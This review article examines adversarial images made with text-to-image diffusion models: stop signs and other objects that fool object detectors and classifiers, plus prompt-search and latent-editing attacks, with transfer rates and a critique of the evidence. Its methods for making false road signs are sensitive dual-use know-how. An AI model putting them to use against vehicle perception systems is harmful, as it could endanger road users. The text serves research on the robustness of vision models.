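# Adversarial images made with text-to-image diffusion models: transfer to image classifiers and object detectors, and the risk of misuse

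## Background: adversarial images, transfer and image generators

An adversarial image is a picture that makes a computer vision model give an answer that people looking at the picture would not give. From 2013 on, researchers made most such images by altering the pixels of a photograph. Text-to-image diffusion models, which generate a picture from a written description, offer another way to make them. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked several of these models for stop signs with features that no real stop sign has, such as a blue face or a rectangular outline. The pictures mostly followed the request. Object detectors, the programs that find and label things in camera footage, still labelled many of them as stop signs, some with high confidence, although nobody had tuned the pictures to the detectors. Sato and colleagues named this the Natural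 Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack.

The finding matters because cars use software of the same general kind to recognize road signs, though it is harder to say how much it matters. To affect a moving car, the picture would have to work on a model that its maker has never had access to, and still work when printed and viewed from a distance by a camera in motion. It would also have to not look like a stop sign to people on the road.

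### What a vision model reports

An image classifier scores a whole picture against every label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Most classifiers have no label for "none of these", so even a meaningless picture gets a label. An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Any detection rate therefore depends partly on the threshold. Sato and colleagues set it at 0.5, so a blue rectangle that the detector labels a stop sign counts as a detection if it scores 0.51 but not if it scores 0.49.

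Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, split a detector's prediction into a box confidence, which estimates whether an object is present, and a list of probabilities over the possible classes. An attacker can hide a real object by pushing either one below its threshold, but must get both above their thresholds to make a false object appear. Zhao and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers for this reason, and also because a detector on a car has to recognize the same object at changing distances and angles. They cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues in which printed images that fooled classifiers failed against two standard detectors. A false "stop sign" from a detector is therefore stronger evidence that an attack works than the same label from a classifier, because the detector could have reported no object.

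Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage object detector, first proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind and then classifies each region (*Connecting the Dots*, 2020). One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD are faster because they predict boxes and class probabilities in a single pass. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, by Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, one Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector took 123 milliseconds per image and one SSD took 15, but the SSD was much less accurate, with a mean average precision of about 62 compared with 95 for the Faster R-CNN.

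DETR, which Carion and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a transformer, the attention-based architecture also used in language models. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features, and the transformer then relates every part of the grid to every other part. DETR has a fixed number of output slots, each of which gives either one labeled box or "no object". Training matches slots to real objects one to one, so DETR does not need the step in which most other detectors delete duplicate boxes. Sato and colleagues included all three designs among their five detectors, so an image that works on all of them is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one.

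### What counts as an adversarial image

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the older, pixel-based definition of an adversarial image. Given a photograph x with true label y and a classifier f, the attacker searches all pictures x′ within a small distance ε of x for the one that maximises the loss L(f(x′), y), which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the paper's benchmark, no colour value may change by more than 16 steps out of 255. Because the distance is small, people still see the same photograph and are not fooled.

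A generated image has no original to stay close to, so the definition of an adversarial image has to change. Kotuliak and colleagues, building on 2018 work by Song and colleagues, replace distance from an original with the judgment of an imagined human observer. If o(x) is the answer a person would give and f(x) is the model's answer, then x is adversarial whenever f(x) ≠ o(x). They also define a narrower class for detectors, in which a person sees an ordinary object that is not on the detector's list, but the detector reports one that is on the list. The blue rectangle belongs to this class if people agree that it is not a stop sign.

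For Sato and colleagues, an attack is valid only if the image fools the model but not people. An image generator may ignore the odd part of a prompt and draw an ordinary red octagon. A detector that labels it a stop sign is then right, and counting the image as an attack would inflate the results. The detection rate alone therefore cannot show how many adversarial images a generator has made. Requiring that the image not fool people also doesn't ensure that an attack goes unnoticed, because people can see that a picture isn't a stop sign and still find it strange enough on a pole to report it.

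Zhao and colleagues distinguish hiding attacks, which make a system miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) hid objects by putting patterns on posters and clothes that lower a detector's "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains anything. The NDD attack is an appearing attack, since the picture itself is the false object. A car that misses a real stop sign may drive into a junction, while one that reports a false stop sign may brake when the drivers behind it do not expect it to.

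The usual explanation for adversarial images comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models learn two kinds of feature. A robust feature still predicts the label after a small change to the picture, even one chosen to weaken that link as much as possible. A non-robust feature also predicts the label across ordinary photographs, so training rewards the model for using it, but a small change can break or reverse the link. On this view, non-robust features are real patterns in the data, though they mean nothing to people.

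Sato and colleagues use "robust" and "non-robust features" in a slightly different sense. Their robust features are shape, colour, text and pattern, four cues that people rely on. A prompt can remove all four, and they suspect that the generator still puts non-robust features into the picture as long as the prompt contains the words "stop sign". The original sense concerns slight changes to an image, and turning a sign from red to blue is more than a slight change. Some coarse texture might also survive slight changes even though no person uses it to recognise a sign. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists reliance on non-robust features only as a possible explanation for adversarial examples in general, and whether it explains those made with diffusion models has to be tested by experiment.

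### Surrogates, targets and transfer

The target model is the one the image is meant to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target's internals. NIST assumes full knowledge, including the training data and architecture, and treats such attacks mainly as a worst-case test for defenders. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the target works, but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

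An attacker with only black-box access to a model can query it with many variants of a picture, observe how its outputs change, and keep the changes that help the attack. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than a thousand queries. That is a small number for an online service that returns a score within a second, but a large one for a carmaker's camera software, where each query may require holding a printed sheet in front of a windscreen and the only output may be an icon on the dashboard.

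A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model while the image is being made. The attacker makes or selects the image with a surrogate model they can access, then tries it on the target. Surrogates are easy to obtain because free, well-documented detectors can be downloaded. The security of a closed commercial system therefore depends partly on how much it differs from the open ones, which outsiders cannot check.

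Pixel attacks often fail to transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 images with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, as the surrogate. With a basic iterative method, ResNet-50 itself misclassified 99.6% of the images, but VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%, and ViT, a transformer, 7.5%. One of the stronger methods in the benchmark raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for ViT. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the method and on how similar the models are, and a high success rate on the surrogate is almost no guide to the rate on other models. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong answer, such as "stop sign".

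### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, a little at an early step and more at each later one, until no trace of the picture remains. At step t the mixture is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A neural network receives x_t and the step number and learns to estimate the noise ε. After many millions of such exercises it can look at a noisy picture and estimate quite well which part is noise.

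To generate an image, the program works in the other direction, starting from pure noise. It has the network estimate the noise in the image, removes some of it, and repeats, often for several dozen steps. The rough layout tends to settle in the early steps and the fine detail in the later ones. Different starting noise gives a different image, so a single prompt can produce as many variants as the user wants.

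A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the network uses at every step to estimate the noise. Many generators use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Most generators also amplify the prompt's effect by computing one noise estimate with the prompt and one without, then moving further along the difference between them. The prompt pulls the picture towards whatever pictures with such captions had in common in the training data, rather than towards a definition of, say, a stop sign. Those common features may well include regularities that people do not notice.

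Some generators, including Stable Diffusion, do the denoising on a compressed version of the picture. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the pixels into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation, and can expand the grid back into pixels. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, about 1/48 of the original amount of data. The autoencoder expands the grid into a picture only after the denoising is finished. Changing a few numbers in the grid changes the picture in a coordinated way, for example along an edge or across a surface, whereas changing a few pixels directly would leave specks.

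### Three ways of using a generator

An attacker can make a prompt-only image by writing a prompt and using whatever the generator produces. This requires no vision model and no mathematics, and Sato and colleagues report that each picture takes a few seconds. But the attacker gives up control, because they have no way to tell from the process which pictures will fool a classifier or detector.

Feedback from a surrogate supplies some of that control. The attacker generates pictures from many wordings, runs each through the surrogate, keeps the wordings that score well and varies them further. Words are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by a tiny amount as a brightness value can, and the search proceeds largely by trial and comparison. The distinction from plain prompting is not sharp, because a surrogate can also be used only to select finished pictures. Sato and colleagues adjusted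 none of their pictures against a vision model, but they used detectors' confidence scores to choose the 11 that they printed for a test on a Tesla.

The most technical approach keeps the prompt the same and changes the latent representation. Since the generator and the surrogate are both differentiable, the attacker can calculate whether raising or lowering each number in the latent brings the surrogate closer to the wrong answer, and adjust them all together. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys the variants. Some find the latent that would reproduce an existing picture (a step called inversion), alter it and generate again. Others use the surrogate to steer each denoising step. A third group makes patches meant to mislead object detectors when someone prints and places them. In each case the generator tends to keep the picture plausible, so the attacker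 can change it much more than a pixel attack allows without the change looking like damage.

Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogue eighteen diffusion-based attacks on classifiers, face recognition and detectors, and sort them by the attacker's access to the target model. They class nine as white-box, eight as grey-box (with access to a surrogate or to part of the target) and one as both white-box and black-box. Many of these studies report transfer to other models, but success rates against the model used to make the images are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a closed system.

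Searching a generator's latent space predates diffusion models. Kotuliak and colleagues did it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that produces pictures with a discriminator trained to tell them from real ones. They searched the latent space of an existing GAN for company logos that a traffic-sign detector would report as signs. When they optimised for the detector alone, the logos looked artificial because the search reached latents unlike those used in the GAN's training. Adding a penalty for such latents to the objective restored the logos' normal look.

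The logos transferred unevenly. Between the two Faster R-CNN detectors, 64% transferred in one direction and 51% in the other. Of the logos made on these two detectors, 17% from one and 28% from the other worked on the SSD. All three detectors were trained on the same traffic-sign dataset, so these rates are probably higher than they would be against a commercial system with unknown training data. Kotuliak and colleagues also describe the adversarial logos as indistinguishable from ordinary GAN output, but they support this with sample pictures and did not test it on people.

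Later GANs could follow a text prompt. Sato and colleagues tested images from one of them, BigSleep, on the same five detectors. BigSleep uses CLIP to steer the image towards the prompt and took at least 20 minutes per image. The detectors reported a stop sign in about 7.5% of its images, well below the overall rates for the diffusion models. When shown BigSleep's output for a plain stop sign prompt, only 4% of participants said they saw a stop sign, so the low detection rate may reflect poor image quality as much as any lack of hidden cues.

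## Images made by prompt alone, tested on detectors and classifiers

Most of what researchers know about prompt-only images comes from one dataset, Natural Denoising Diffusion Attack (NDDA), which Sato and colleagues built to test their attack. They wanted pictures of common objects both with and without the cues that people use to recognise them. Earlier research on human vision had identified shape, texture and colour as the most important cues. Sato and colleagues split texture into text and pattern, because people may not accept a sign as a stop sign if it doesn't have the word "STOP".

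Their prompts "remove" a feature by asking for something else in its place, such as an unusual shape or colour, a different word, or a pattern painted over the surface. The name of the object always stays in the prompt. Each of the four features can be normal or changed, which gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of stop-sign prompt, and each generator made 50 pictures for each kind. The main tests used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF. The pictures also show fire hydrants and horses, for which the prompts change only shape, colour and pattern.

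All three objects are on the label list of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined and named by people, so the team could use free detectors already trained on those labels. They also chose these three because detectors had reported them more often than other objects in preliminary tests on generated images, so the results describe objects on which the attack works fairly well, not objects in general.

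The five detectors, all trained on COCO, were YOLOv3, YOLOv5, DETR, Faster R-CNN and RTMDet, a fast detector from 2022. An image counted as a success if the detector reported at least one stop sign anywhere in it with a confidence of 0.5 or more. The rates below are shares of digital images, which were not printed or filmed with a moving camera. A generator may draw a whole street, and an ordinary stop sign in the background would count as much as the unusual one in front.

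### Stop signs

The published results cover six of the sixteen kinds of prompt. These are the share of images in which the detectors reported a stop sign, averaged over the five detectors:

| Feature changed in the prompt | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
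| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Changing one feature usually left the rate high. The 88% in Sato and colleagues' abstract is the DeepFloyd IF result for changed text. This is a fairly easy case, because a picture in which only the word differs may still show a red octagon on a post. Training on images that rarely show a red octagon with any other word does little to make a detector rely on the word.

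Changing the shape or pattern made more difference, but the effects varied by generator. Changing the shape halved the rate for Stable Diffusion 2 but lowered it by only nine points for DALL-E 2. Changing the pattern nearly halved the rate for DALL-E 2 and lowered it by six points for Stable Diffusion 2. The detectors were the same each time, so the difference must come from the images. One generator may have followed a given instruction more thoroughly than another, or drawn different things around the changed feature, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

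Changing all four features cut the detection rate sharply for every generator. In their introduction, Sato and colleagues write that detectors still recognise 32% of the generated stop signs after this, but that figure is for DeepFloyd IF, the highest of the three generators, and the mean is 22%. Their overall averages (68% for DALL-E 2, 57% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 76% for DeepFloyd IF) are raised by the pictures from plain prompts, which a detector ought to recognise. Without those pictures, the averages fall to about 62%, 54% and 71%.

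The results with all four features changed look quite different when broken down by detector:

| Generator | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN | RTMDet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 12% | 0% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 30% | 6% | 48% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60% | 0% | 34% | 34% | 32% | 32% |

YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 30 of the 50 DeepFloyd IF pictures, DETR and Faster R-CNN in 17 each, RTMDet in 16 and YOLOv5 in none. That makes 80 detections in 250 attempts, or 32%. This average is close to the rates for DETR, Faster R-CNN and RTMDet, but an attacker would have succeeded with 60% of the pictures against YOLOv3 and none against YOLOv5. Fifty pictures are too few to prove that YOLOv5 is immune, since a detector with a true rate of 5% would report nothing in about one such test in 13, but chance cannot explain the gap between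 0% and 60%.

YOLOv5 detected fewer stop signs in general. With plain prompts, it detected one in 76% of DALL-E 2's pictures, 50% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 88% of DeepFloyd IF's, compared with 100%, 86% and 100% for Faster R-CNN. Some of YOLOv5's apparent resistance may come from lower confidence in generated signs of any kind, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 turns into missed detections. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when all four features changed in the DeepFloyd IF pictures, YOLOv5's detection rate fell from 88% to 0%, while Faster R-CNN's fell from 100% to 34%.

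The resistance also doesn't seem to come from a detector being newer. In their supplement, Sato and colleagues repeated the stop-sign test with YOLOv8, a later detector in the same family, and found it generally more vulnerable than YOLOv5, particularly to pictures from DALL-E 2. A developer could not have known beforehand which version would be more resistant.

### Other objects, and classifiers

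The results for fire hydrants and horses make the attack look less regular. With every feature changed, the average detection rates for hydrants were 4% for DALL-E 2, 3% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 47% for DeepFloyd IF. For horses they were 9%, 53% and 26%. Stable Diffusion 2 thus had the lowest rate for hydrants and the highest for horses, so it makes little sense to call one generator more dangerous than another without naming the object. (The DeepFloyd IF average for hydrants may also be wrong, since it includes a rate of 7% for DETR, which a set of 50 pictures cannot give.)

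YOLOv5 remained hard to fool with pictures in which every feature was changed. In five of the nine sets of these pictures (three objects from each of three generators), it never reported the named object. Its highest rate was 12%, for Stable Diffusion 2's pictures of horses.

For hydrants, shape mattered far more than it did for stop signs. Changing only the shape cut the average detection rate from 86% to 14% with DALL-E 2 and from 82% to 12% with Stable Diffusion 2, though only from 96% to 52% with DeepFloyd IF. So detectors sometimes depend heavily on a cue that people also use. For horses, prompts that asked for a different shape raised the detection rate with all three generators, from 74% to 86% with DALL-E 2. The generators probably had no good way to follow the instruction and drew horses of the usual shape, since a horse of the wrong shape is unlikely to be easier to recognise than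 an ordinary one.

Sato and colleagues later extended the detector test to fifteen COCO objects, including cars, traffic lights, cats and carrots. They ran six detectors, including YOLOv8, for a total of 90 object-detector pairs per generator. With every feature changed, the median detection rate was above zero for all three generators. This means only that in at least half of the pairs, the detector reported the object in at least one picture. It does not show how far the rates for stop signs apply to other objects.

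Sato and colleagues trained four standard classifier designs themselves (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNeXt), using objects cut out of COCO photographs, with 500 pictures for each label. The table compares the average rates for detectors and classifiers when the prompt changes every feature.

| Object | Tested on | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
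| Stop sign | Detectors | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| Stop sign | Classifiers | 51% | 47% | 78% |
| Fire hydrant | Detectors | 4% | 3% | 47% |
| Fire hydrant | Classifiers | 60% | 38% | 85% |
| Horse | Detectors | 9% | 53% | 26% |
| Horse | Classifiers | 16% | 53% | 46% |

The paper's summary figures for classifiers are at least 47% for stop signs, 38% for fire hydrants and 16% for horses. Each is the average for the generator that did worst on that object, so the typical rate is higher. The classifiers differed less among themselves than the detectors did, and all four had rates of at least 10% on each of the nine sets.

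The classifiers' rates for stop signs and hydrants are much higher than the detectors', more than ten times higher for Stable Diffusion 2's hydrants. One likely reason is that a classifier has to choose a label. "Stop sign" is the only road sign among COCO's 80 labels, so a blue board on a post has no better label available. The detectors could report nothing, and usually did for DALL-E 2's stop signs. The classifiers were also trained on different and far fewer pictures, so the forced choice may not explain the whole gap.

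Still, 51% is far above the one in 80 expected from random guessing, so something in those pictures points to "stop sign" rather than "kite" or "bench". It need not be hidden from people, because a flat panel beside a road may be enough when the other classes fit so poorly.

### The comparison with BigSleep

Sato and colleagues also tested whether the effect was new with diffusion models by running six of the stop-sign prompts through the GAN-based BigSleep. The detection rate was 7.5%, and they conclude that the capability was slight in older generators and became much stronger with diffusion models.

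It is unclear whether the 7.5% for BigSleep, the GAN, is an average over all six kinds of prompt or the rate with every feature changed. The paper compares it with the rates of 28% or more that Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF reached with every feature changed. If the 7.5% is also the rate with every feature changed, DALL-E 2, at 6%, did slightly worse than BigSleep, and the claim that all the diffusion models did far better is wrong for the pictures that matter most. If it is an overall average, the gap between BigSleep and the diffusion models is very wide, though BigSleep's poor picture quality may account for much of it.

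In the supplement, Sato and colleagues suspect that BigSleep's few successes come from CLIP's text guidance and not from anything particular to GANs. Many diffusion models also use CLIP, so if they are right, that guidance could matter more than the denoising process they named the attack after. But BigSleep differs from the diffusion models in design, picture quality and probably training data, so a single comparison can't show which explanation is correct.

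### How to read the rates

No vision model was used to make the NDDA pictures, so there is no surrogate and every detector is a target. If a picture fools several detectors, they share a susceptibility to something that was in the picture from the start. An attacker also avoids the risk of choosing a poor surrogate.

It also means that these rates should not be compared directly with the transfer rates of optimised images. A transfer rate often counts only images that have already fooled the surrogate, whereas the NDDA rates count every image the generator produced. An attacker could discard the images that don't fool YOLOv3 and might then do better than 34% against DETR. How much better depends on whether the same images fool both detectors, which average rates don't show. In the DeepFloyd IF row, anywhere from 0 to 16 of the 50 images could have fooled all four vulnerable detectors. The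 difference matters a lot to an attacker who doesn't know which detector a system uses. The images are public, so other researchers could measure the overlap.

A more serious weakness is that Sato and colleagues sorted the pictures by prompt and not by what the pictures show. The "all four" set contains pictures whose prompts asked for four changes, whether or not the generator made them. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check every picture to confirm that people would not see the named object, because having people check the whole dataset would have cost too much. Their user study covered only a small sample. The horse results suggest that this is a real problem for at least one object. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that NDD images often keep the word "STOP",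 and they measured a success rate of only 15.3% for the attack. They had some reason to stress its faults because they were presenting a rival method, but two of them also co-authored the original study.

Each detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of pictures that fool the detector but don't look like the object to people. The true share may be close to this limit for some sets and far below it for others. The limit is probably least informative where the prompt changed only one feature.

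The dataset also lacks an easily added control, a matching set of pictures from prompts that don't name the object. For example, a prompt could ask for a sign of the same odd shape and colour without calling it a stop sign. These pictures would show how often the detectors report a stop sign for any unusual sign. If the rate were nearly as high, the detectors would just be bad at telling stop signs from other signs. A much lower rate would mean that the words "stop sign" add something to the picture that the detectors respond to. People might be able to see it too, because the name may affect more than shape, colour, text and pattern, for instance by adding a pale border, a metal post or a street corner.

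The five detectors differ in design, but they and all the classifiers learned from COCO, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on other data. A carmaker that trains its model on many kinds of road sign teaches it to tell a stop sign from dozens of similar objects, which COCO's labels never require. The Tesla that Sato and colleagues tested with printed pictures probably runs the only model in their study with substantially different training data.

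### Newer generators and detectors

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 date from 2022 and DeepFloyd IF from 2023. Sato and colleagues have since enlarged the dataset to 45,820 pictures from seven generators, adding DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Google Duet and Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, the detection rates in the paper and its supplement come from the three original diffusion models and BigSleep, except in the small Tesla test, which included pictures from Google Duet and Adobe Firefly. The added pictures are useful to other researchers but don't by themselves show how well the attack works.

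*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, comes closest to repeating the original experiment. The team wrote fifteen NDD-style prompts for stop signs, generated 50 new images from each, inserted them digitally into background photographs and measured a detector's confidence from a range of simulated viewing angles. Confidence generally fell as the prompts changed more features, which agrees with the original results. However, prompts that changed the same number of features still differed a good deal, and only a minority of the fifteen had much success. These results support the basic finding with new images, but also suggest that an attacker can't rely on an arbitrary prompt of this kind. The numbers can't be compared directly with the rates above because Ji and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is older than Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, and averaged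 confidence scores instead of counting detections above a threshold.

In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) tested the older, released NDDA pictures on somewhat newer detectors by pasting them into six road scenes. The pictures with every feature changed fooled YOLOv5, RT-DETR and YOLOv10 about 5% to 10% of the time on average.

No one seems to have published a replication with image generators and detectors from 2025 or 2026. Newer generators tend to follow instructions more closely, so detection rates should fall if part of the original success came from octagons and "STOP" lettering that the older ones failed to remove. The rates may not fall if the words "stop sign" bring in cues that instructions about shape, colour, text or pattern don't affect. In that case, better generators would make the attack more useful, because fewer of the images that fool a detector would also look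 like stop signs to people.

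## Images optimised against one classifier and tested on others

Researchers have used surrogate classifiers to search for better prompts and to change latent representations. The prompt searches create images from text. Most latent methods edit an existing photograph, so they are less direct evidence of what text-to-image generators make possible. However, researchers have measured their transfer much more thoroughly.

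In almost all of these experiments, the picture shows the named object, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives any other label. The NDD attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular label to a picture that does not show that object. The success rates below are therefore closer to those of a hiding attack than an appearing attack. Each rate is the share of images that a classifier labels wrongly, including the few it would have got wrong without any attack.

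### Searching for the words

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, asked Midjourney, a commercial generator, for pictures of ten kinds of animal. Their prompts follow a template in which the animal stays fixed while other words, such as those for colour, weather and pose, can vary. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, starts from random choices of these words. It generates several pictures from each prompt p, runs them through the surrogate and gives the prompt a score:

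F(p) = ASR(p) + λ · SEM(p)

ASR(p) is the share of the prompt's pictures that the surrogate misclassifies. SEM(p) is CLIP's estimate of how well the pictures match a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and λ sets the weight of SEM(p) in the score. The method is more likely to reuse words from high-scoring prompts in the next round. It needs no access to the internals of the generator or the surrogate, so it works with a closed product like Midjourney.

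The CLIP term is included because the easiest way to stop a classifier from labelling an image as a cat is to generate something that hardly looks like one. Ten volunteers rated how much of the named animal they could find in the pictures, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it. Without the term, many apparent successes would have been pictures that people couldn't identify either. Some pictures may still be doubtful at an average of 8.1, and the volunteers rated separate sets of 50, not the pictures in the transfer test.

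ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier trained on the large public photograph collection ImageNet, misclassified 4.1% of the pictures from plain prompts. The rate was 36.5% with random words in the template and 84.7% after the search. So odd descriptions caused many errors even without the search, which added about 48 percentage points.

For the transfer test, Zhu and colleagues optimised 100 images against each of three surrogates and ran them through a wide set of other classifiers. These are the percentages that most of the targets misclassified:

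| Classifier tested | Images made on ResNet | Images made on ViT | Images made on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 97 (surrogate) | 84 | 79 |
| VGG | 89 | 93 | 82 |
| Inception-v3 | 92 | 99 | 84 |
| DenseNet | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| MobileNet | 88 | 89 | 84 |
| EfficientNet | 91 | 96 | 72 |
| SqueezeNet | 88 | 93 | 81 |
| ViT | 91 | 95 (surrogate) | 88 |
| Swin-L | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 91 | 88 | 77 (surrogate) |

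These rates are far higher than is usual for pixel attacks. The images also fool other classifiers about as often as they fool the surrogate, and those made on ConvNeXt-L fooled ViT more often than ConvNeXt-L itself. With 100 images per surrogate, differences of a few points could be chance, but the results don't show the usual steep drop in success rate from surrogate to target.

The likely reason is that the search found pictures that are hard for classifiers in general, not just for the surrogate. For example, the successful prompts often mentioned fog and clothing. When Zhu and colleagues searched Google for real photographs matching such descriptions, ResNet-101 misclassified 42% of them, compared with 14% of those matching random descriptions. The test used only 50 photographs per group, but it suggests much of the effect comes from things people can see.

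Two things limit what the table shows. First, the random-word control exists only for ResNet-101, so it is unclear how often the other classifiers would have failed without any search. AlexNet, an old network that misclassified 86% of the images optimised against ResNet, might do badly on most strange pictures of animals. Second, if the target classifiers chose among only the ten animals, random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. Error rates near 90% would then mean that the classifiers could get almost no information from the pictures about which animal they showed. Those rates would not show that the classifiers agreed on the same wrong animal, as they would need to for a false stop sign to work.

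The prompts also worked in other generators, though less well. Prompts optimised with Midjourney produced images that fooled ResNet-101 93% of the time in Midjourney, 78% in DALL-E 2, 73% in Stable Diffusion and 63% in DALL-E 3.

### Changing the latent representation of a photograph

DiffAttack, an early method that edits a photograph through its latent representation, comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*. It recovers the photograph's latent by inversion, changes it and generates the picture again. The search minimises a sum of three terms:

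L = α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure

The first term falls as the surrogate classifier's prediction gets worse. The second term, L_transfer, uses the diffusion model as an extra surrogate. When the model generates a cat, its attention to the word "cat" concentrates on the part of the image containing the cat, and L_transfer falls as that attention spreads more evenly over the whole image. The third term falls as the image's layout gets closer to the original's. α, β and γ weight the three terms.

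Chen, Chen and colleagues expected the second term to improve transfer, because a change that confuses a generator trained on a vast number of images might also confuse other models. In their test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it helped only slightly, lowering the average accuracy of the other classifiers from 66.5% to 65.4%.

The first and third terms conflict. A large change to the latent gives the attack more ways to fool the classifier, but it may also turn the cat into something else, in which case the classifier's new answer may be right. DiffAttack reduces this risk by changing only the later part of the denoising process, when the layout is mostly fixed.

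Chen, Chen and colleagues measured picture quality using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures after a neural network has reduced each picture to a list of features. A lower FID means more similar sets. The unaltered photographs had an FID of 57.8 against a larger set of ImageNet photographs. Halving the part of the process that could be changed reduced the FID of the adversarial images from 97.9 to 66.7, and the measures to preserve structure brought it down to 62.3. FID compares whole sets, so it cannot measure whether a person would notice the change to any one picture.

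Chen, Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack with 1,000 photographs on eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the model the images were optimised against, DiffAttack fooled the surrogate with 96.3% of the images and the other ten classifiers with 60.8% on average, at an FID of 62.6 (lower is better). The best pixel attack reached 100% and 59.1%, at an FID of 79.8. DiffAttack's images were therefore much cleaner but transferred only slightly better. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack led in transfer by about 11 percentage points, while pixel attacks transferred better with Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt. The researchers also tried to make other models give one chosen wrong label, and report low transfer for DiffAttack and every attack they compared it with.

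Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, treat the two conflicting aims, staying close to the original photograph and fooling the surrogate, one after the other. Their method, adversary preference alignment (APA), first trains a small add-on to the generator on the photograph, so that the generator keeps redrawing that photograph even from a disturbed latent. It then changes the latent to fool the surrogate. When they combined both aims in a single objective instead, giving more weight to likeness reduced the success rate.

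With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the strongest version of APA fooled the surrogate with 99.7% of the images and nine other classifiers with 88.0% on average. ACA, a diffusion attack from 2023, reached 59.5% on the same nine. Jiang and colleagues also report that APA scored better than ACA (0.23 against 0.37) on LPIPS, which measures the difference between an edited picture and its original (0 means no difference). A variant of APA that changes the numerical encoding of the prompt instead of the latent lowered LPIPS to 0.09, but its transfer also fell, to 62.1%.

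To calculate how a change to the latent affects the finished picture, earlier methods store every intermediate denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *IDATA* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recalculates each step when needed, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. It also allows only coarse changes to the latent, because Pan and colleagues expected coarse patterns to affect more models. Their test did not support this, as the restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, although it improved LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138.

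With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA reached 97.7% on the surrogate and 62.7% on ten other classifiers, with an FID of 59.8 and an LPIPS of 0.133. DiffAttack's transfer in the same comparison was 60.9%. Across four surrogates, IDATA's lead over DiffAttack was about two to four points. (For Inception-v3, the published averages of 43.0% and 39.3% include the surrogate itself, although the column heading excludes it. Without the surrogate, they are 37.6% and 34.6%.)

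### From convolutional networks to transformers

An average over many target classifiers can hide large differences between them. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image and combines their outputs layer by layer. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer on. Two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs tend to rely on similar local patterns, so a change that misleads one will often mislead the other. A transformer may rely more on other features, which makes it a better stand-in for an unknown system.

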